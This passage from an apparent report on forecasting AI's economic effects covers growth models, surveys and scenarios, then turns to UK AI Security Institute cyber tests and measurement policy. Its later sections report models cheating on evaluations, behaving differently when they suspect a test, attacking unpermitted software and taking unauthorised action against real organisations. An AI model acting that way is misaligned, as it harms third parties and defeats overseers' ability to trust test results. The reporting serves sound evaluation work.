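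Nordhaus then tested American data for six signs of such a process. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reruns three of the six tests and adds several new measures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: about 1 | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
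| Productivity growth rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: slowly falling | Dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong, on three measures |
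| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | Negative | Dropped: no regular data |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. The actual share was around 40 per cent and rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80 per cent near 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

That date comes from a straight line fitted to data that predate today's AI. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and made stronger modeling assumptions than people who fit curves to long-run growth. Automation also appears in national accounts only after firms have adopted it. The tests are therefore much better at detecting a singularity that has already reached the economy than at predicting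 one.

The Stanford lab also found that Nordhaus may have been wrong to expect capital to rise relative to output. If machines eventually need no workers, each one might produce far more output, and the ratio of capital to output would fall. In that case, the slow fall he observed is not evidence against a singularity.

Of the lab's twelve indicators, two showed strong evidence of a transformation in July 2026, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it is above 80 per cent of the values that the lab simulates from the indicator's behaviour before 2020. Six indicators passed, compared with the two or three that would be expected to pass by chance. But the lab compares each indicator with its trend value for 2010, not with the trend extended to the present, so a series that has merely kept rising at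 its old pace can count as evidence. Both of the strong indicators are series of this kind. The lab chose this rule because it considers a persistent trend informative, but such a trend doesn't show whether anything changed when AI arrived.

Economists also disagree about the latest productivity figures. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He took this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the rise looks more like the one in 2009, when measured productivity grew because employers cut labour faster than output fell. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output accelerated to about 5 per cent a year. Five months after Brynjolfsson's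 estimate, his lab's tracker still rated labour productivity as neutral.

### Why the slowest task matters

Many economists expect modest growth even if AI becomes extremely capable, because production requires many different tasks and the hardest to automate hold back the rest. AI research is limited in the same way.

Suppose an economy has only two tasks, desk work and physical work, which are equally important at the start. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so doing more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If *x* is the amount of desk work and *y* the amount of physical work, output is

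*Y* = 2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*)

| Desk work | Physical work | Output | Share of spending on desk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 18.2 | 9% |

An AI that does unlimited desk work for free only doubles output. Most of that gain comes early, and increasing desk work from ten times its original level to a hundred times adds just 9 per cent. If robots then multiply physical work by ten, output immediately rises more than ninefold. An economy like this could fall short of forecasts for years and then grow explosively once the last bottleneck is removed.

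The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it were 2 instead of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in desk work alone would raise output about thirtyfold.

Charles Jones, whose work on 150 years of stable growth supports the case for slow diffusion, is the best-known defender of the bottleneck argument. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He still considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate. He also warns that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one part of a system.

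In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that, within a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automating a task therefore brings continuing gains as well as a one-time saving, because the task then improves at the machines' faster rate. The switch to this faster rate accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a conversation with Jones and Tonetti.

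Their simulations of the future vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to their paper, argues that even this is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier. So the bottleneck argument is mostly about when growth will speed up, and bottlenecks would limit growth permanently only if some essential task could never be automated.

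### Growth without workers

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) worked out what happens if no task still requires people, so that machines could build and run more machines on their own.

In the budget office's growth equation, TFP growth of 1 per cent eventually produces output growth of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 per cent a year, if hours worked are constant. The 0.6 is the income share of labour, the one input that investment cannot increase. If machines do all the work, the only such inputs left are land and other natural resources. Trammell and Korinek use a share of 5 per cent for these. With the same TFP growth of 1 per cent, output then grows by 1/0.05, or 20 per cent a year, which is Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

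This calculation assumes that resources keep a constant share of income as the economy grows. If they became a bottleneck like the physical work in the table, growth would eventually stall. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen soon, because the world uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy it receives from sunlight. They don't say how likely full automation is.

### What 560 people expect

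Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the question to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With moderate progress, it can do almost any five-day freelance software job. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

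On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years ending on each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
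| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Klement writes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that slow AI progress leads to essentially no acceleration in growth in these forecasts, and moderate progress adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth over the next five years.

The forecasts for rapid progress are surprisingly low. The median economist expects that even after twenty years of adoption, machines that were better than people at most tasks and no more expensive would make the US economy grow only about as fast as it did from 1992 to 2001, its last decade of growth above 3.5 per cent. Trammell and Korinek's formula would give several times that rate if the machines could do every task.

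The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the economists' reasons, which include slow adoption and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some expected ageing, trade wars or political instability to offset part of the gain, and others thought rapid progress might cause social collapse or lead many people to stop working. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

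As with the budget office's projection, slow adoption is a better reason to expect low growth in 2030 than in 2050. War, collapse or a political decision to restrict AI could keep growth low for much longer. The lack of a precedent is the weakest reason, since the scenario itself has no precedent. The economists were far from certain, though, and their typical 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

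The economists surveyed may also be unrepresentative. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, about 3 per cent, completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists were among those Karger and colleagues had invited for being well known. Reweighting the economists by experience and continent made little difference, but it can't correct for any particular interest they had in the subject.

### An AI company's scenarios

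In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), whose fastest scenario has the economy growing by 15 per cent a year in 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people's beliefs about how powerful AI is, though the researchers state that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's. Korinek and Jones, the lead authors, also wrote about growth without workers and about bottlenecks.

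| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do (logarithm) | 35% (0.30) | 57% (0.45) | 123% (0.80) |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Annual GDP growth** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
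| **GDP compared with no AI** | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| **Labour's share of income** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The rise in TFP is roughly labour's 0.6 share of income multiplied by each of the top three rows, with the gain expressed as a logarithm. In the extreme scenario that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14 per cent. GDP rises by more than twice as much because firms also build far more capital to run the automated tasks.

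Growth of 15 per cent here comes from AI spreading through office work within a few years, not from the start of a singularity. AI affects only cognitive tasks in the model, which make up 62 per cent of the total, so the surge would fade as those tasks ran out unless robots then took over physical work. The framework leaves out much of the feedback between research and automation, and Korinek and colleagues state that it cannot produce a singularity. It also omits catastrophic risks, so it could not produce either of the Dallas Fed's singularity lines.

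The conflict of interest matters most for the inputs, because the estimate of how many tasks AI affects today comes from records of how people use Claude. However, anyone can replace the inputs in an online version of the model. A company that only wanted to advertise its product would also be unlikely to publish a scenario in which almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter work backwards from spending instead of choosing such inputs. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and planned roughly double that for 2026. They calculate that a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to match the increase in investment. This estimate reflects the firms' expectations, which could be wrong.

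### Capability or its effect?

Forecasters can disagree about growth because they expect different AI capabilities or because they disagree about how the same capabilities would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about capabilities. But Karger and colleagues split the variation in their long-run forecasts between these two sources and found that most of it came from disagreement about the economic effects.

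In the economists' median forecasts for 2050, rapid AI progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 14 to 50 per cent would add less than 0.4 points to expected growth. Keeping the probability at 14 per cent but assuming that rapid progress brings growth of 15 per cent instead of 3.5 would add 1.6 points.

The Anthropic Institute's framework leads to a similar answer. TFP would rise by about 1.8 per cent with the extreme scenario's reach and the modest scenario's use and gains, and by about 5.8 per cent with the reverse. The division isn't clean, because a more capable AI would bring larger gains on each task and people would use it more. Cunningham may disagree with Karger and colleagues partly because they draw that line in different places.

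Growth forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the answers into the model, median growth in 2030 was 5.3 per cent. When Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Karger and colleagues asked for a five-year average, which hides a surge at the end. But they also showed participants the historical figures, and people may have stayed close to those without working out what their own beliefs about AI imply. The model could also overestimate growth, because it assumes that firms turn time saved on a task into output more smoothly than they really do.

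The scenarios diverge in AI use before they diverge much in GDP. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for those tasks a tenth of the time, so AI did about 1.4 per cent of all work. On their curves, that share reaches about 1.9 per cent by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 per cent in the substantial one and 4.5 per cent in the extreme one. Almost all the divergence in output comes after 2027. An agency that could measure AI's share of work accurately would therefore have an early indication of which path the economy was on. The current figure is a rough estimate based on Claude's usage records and a Census Bureau survey. The survey records whether firms use AI, which overstates how much of their work AI does.

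## The UK AI Security Institute and what governments can measure

The Congressional Budget Office and the Dallas Fed work from economic data, which AI affects only after firms have adopted it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models directly, often before companies release them. It therefore relies less on projecting from outside than a budget office does, but fast progress has still surprised it.

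The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. It had more than thirty technical researchers by the spring of 2024. In 2025 it adopted its present name, along with what it called a more focused remit. In its first two years, AISI studied the abilities of more than 30 leading systems in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

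The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with companies through voluntary agreements. It has announced partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes tests before and after release.

### A trend that two models broke

AISI tracks models' cyber skill with a time horizon like the one METR uses for software. The horizon is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Experts have timed over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

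AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, so the projected date for reaching eight hours depends heavily on the estimated doubling time.

| Date of AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Eight-hour horizon, starting from Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | Around the start of 2029 |
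| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | Around September 2027 |

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the model was probably more than a year ahead of even the faster trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a new, faster trend.

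AISI sensibly warns that its curve is not a prediction. But it publishes the trend to help governments prepare, and an official who planned around it would have acted much too late.

The measured trend also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. The limit makes recent models look weaker than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In later work, AISI found that raising such limits changes both how capable the best models look and how fast they appear to improve.

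### From the small network to the hardest one

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks, which takes many steps in a row. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

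AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing that.

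The test conditions were partly unrealistic. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that favoured the models: AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. But more computing power or a human helper might have improved their results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, concluded that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

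AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. If AISI had been 90 per cent sure, its forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81.

This missed forecast fits a pattern. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI's statement that AI cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it raised its forecasts throughout the year. AISI therefore probably updated too slowly on the evidence, even though it had early access to the models and its own test results.

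The tests gave about five months' warning, from Mythos Preview's first success in April to GPT-6 Astra's release in September. AISI took about as long to build the harder test. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for more than two months when AISI published the result, although the public version has safeguards against such attacks. Governments can shorten this delay by building tests well beyond what current models can do, as AISI tried to do. Counting completed steps also gives them more warning than recording a pass or fail, because the count can rise for months before any model finishes.

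Direct tests give better warning of which capabilities will become freely available. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC used a similar lag of four to six months to predict that anyone will be able to download models comparable to Astra during 2027. Once a closed model passes a test, a government can therefore estimate roughly when open models will pass it, but AISI cautioned that the lag it measured doesn't establish whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

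### When a model suspects a test

A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, even if it knew the network was simulated. A failure is less informative, because the model might be hiding an ability. Passes also need checking, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Tests of behaviour are much more vulnerable because they are supposed to show what a model will do in ordinary use, and a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

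Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, it will misbehave in about 1.4 per cent of all test runs. If it suspects a test in only a tenth of ordinary uses, it will misbehave in 9.1 per cent of all ordinary uses, more than six times as often.

Testers could look only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. With 4 per cent of runs left, they would need about 7,500 runs in total to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs. The method also fails if the model is suspicious without mentioning it. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that GPT-6 Astra already did this, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

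The 96 per cent figure measures how often the thought occurred to the model, whether or not it changed what the model did. Anthropic has a stricter measure, based on the model's internal workings, of how often awareness of a test shapes a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results.

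OpenAI has tried to measure the effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real cases. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

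The models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. They respected warnings 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because a warning then looked like a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. But their study shows that test awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so testers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

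More realistic tests help only for a while, because each generation of models is better at spotting inconsistencies. In one exercise, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before release. The model attacked software it had no permission to touch in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of these results.

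AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine evaluations. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, reported that models from both companies were involved. The incident provides some independent evidence that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations. It also shows that direct testing carries risks that an office making only projections doesn't face.

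In May 2026, AISI forecast that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's cyber forecasts had also underestimated the speed of change, though they got the direction right.

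### What only the companies know

Testing a finished model reveals little about how quickly its developer is making the next one. Most of the evidence about that speed is inside the companies, which use their best systems internally first, so outsiders could be slow to notice research accelerating. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors.

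| What companies would report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| How they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers | The returns to research effort, and so whether automated research would speed up or fade |
| How far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs hold up progress | Whether a bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion |
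| The share of research contributions that AI produces | How close research is to full automation |
| How fast algorithms become more efficient | Whether progress is already accelerating |
| How they decide to use research AI more widely, where it influences high-stakes decisions and who oversees it | Whether people could still notice and correct a serious problem |
| Incidents involving internal AI systems | Whether control is already failing |

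The first two rows would improve forecasts, and the next two would help detect an explosion that had already begun. The spending figures may be the most valuable, because current estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain to determine whether an explosion is possible.

Current law requires much less. Chan and colleagues reviewed mandatory reporting rules, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and found that they either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't prescribe a measure of research automation. The EU code asks companies that sign it to estimate, where possible, when their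 models will reach the next level of risk. The companies have excellent data for this forecast, but regulators can't check it without the same data.

Federal rules in the United States were even weaker in mid-2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for testing leading models. In the same article, the policy commentator Dave Kasten pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. A month's delay is tolerable at the present pace of research, but if research sped up tenfold, the government would miss as much progress in that month as now takes ten months.

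A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have gone further by requiring regular audits of whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company followed its own rules. The draft gave nobody the power to enforce the auditors' advice, though an aide said the final version would. Transformer doubted that Congress would pass the bill.

Companies have volunteered some of the evidence. Anthropic has let in METR's researchers, and thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring some companies to accept such evaluators, modeled on the inspectors that American regulators station at nuclear plants.

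OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it to follow instructions and reason. A model that gives each correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, although publishing it helps competitors.

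In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Models became far more capable in that time, mostly through later stages of training that perplexity doesn't cover. A government that relied on perplexity alone would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. The measure has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so it is still useful alongside others. But it doesn't show which abilities a model will have, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at which level.

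### Ranges instead of a central forecast

International bodies have mostly avoided the single-number forecasts that a budget office needs. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and AISI coordinates, reviews the evidence and describes where experts disagree. Its 2026 edition treats slower progress, continued progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible paths to 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described four scenarios for the same period, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

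Unlike the CBO's baseline, this approach includes unlikely fast scenarios. It is also a fair description of what experts believe. The drawback is that almost any outcome will fall within the range. Without probabilities, a finance ministry also can't work out how much to spend on preparing for each trajectory.

The institute's tests could make the ranges more useful. The doubling time AISI measures should lengthen if progress is slowing and keep shrinking if it is accelerating. Over six months, a time horizon that doubles every eight months grows 1.7-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 2.4-fold. With enough long tasks, testers could probably distinguish these rates within a year. The OECD could then state in advance which results would count against each trajectory. The tests would help less with the economic consequences, which economists disagree about even when they assume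 the same AI capabilities.

### Measurement without an agreed response

Better measurement changes little if nobody has decided what to do about the results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the institute's trends report is not meant to make policy recommendations. After models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The advice was good, but Engadget reported that the official who gave it said only the urgency was new.

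Measurement can be useful even without a law. AISI shares its findings with companies, which use them to improve their safeguards. Its testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours for the next. Not all of that increase was due to AISI, and its testers still found some way past the protections of every system they tested.

The objection is much stronger for measures that take a long time to prepare. Suppose a government decides that a cyber time horizon of 12 hours would be dangerous, and it needs 12 months to put a defence in place. It has to start while the horizon is still well below 12 hours, and how far below depends on the doubling time.

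| Doubling time | Horizon at which the government must start |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 2 hours |
| 3 months | 45 minutes |

Suppose a government had wanted twelve months to prepare before the time horizon of AI systems reached 12 hours. Using AISI's November 2025 estimate that the horizon doubled every eight months, it would have planned to start when the horizon reached 4 hours 15 minutes. If the horizon then doubled every 4.7 months, the government would have had seven months to prepare, or four and a half if it doubled every three months.

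Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Because AISI has often had to raise its forecasts, a government should set the threshold for activating a response lower than the latest trend implies. It would sometimes pay for a defence before it needed one, but it could cancel the work if later tests showed progress slowing.
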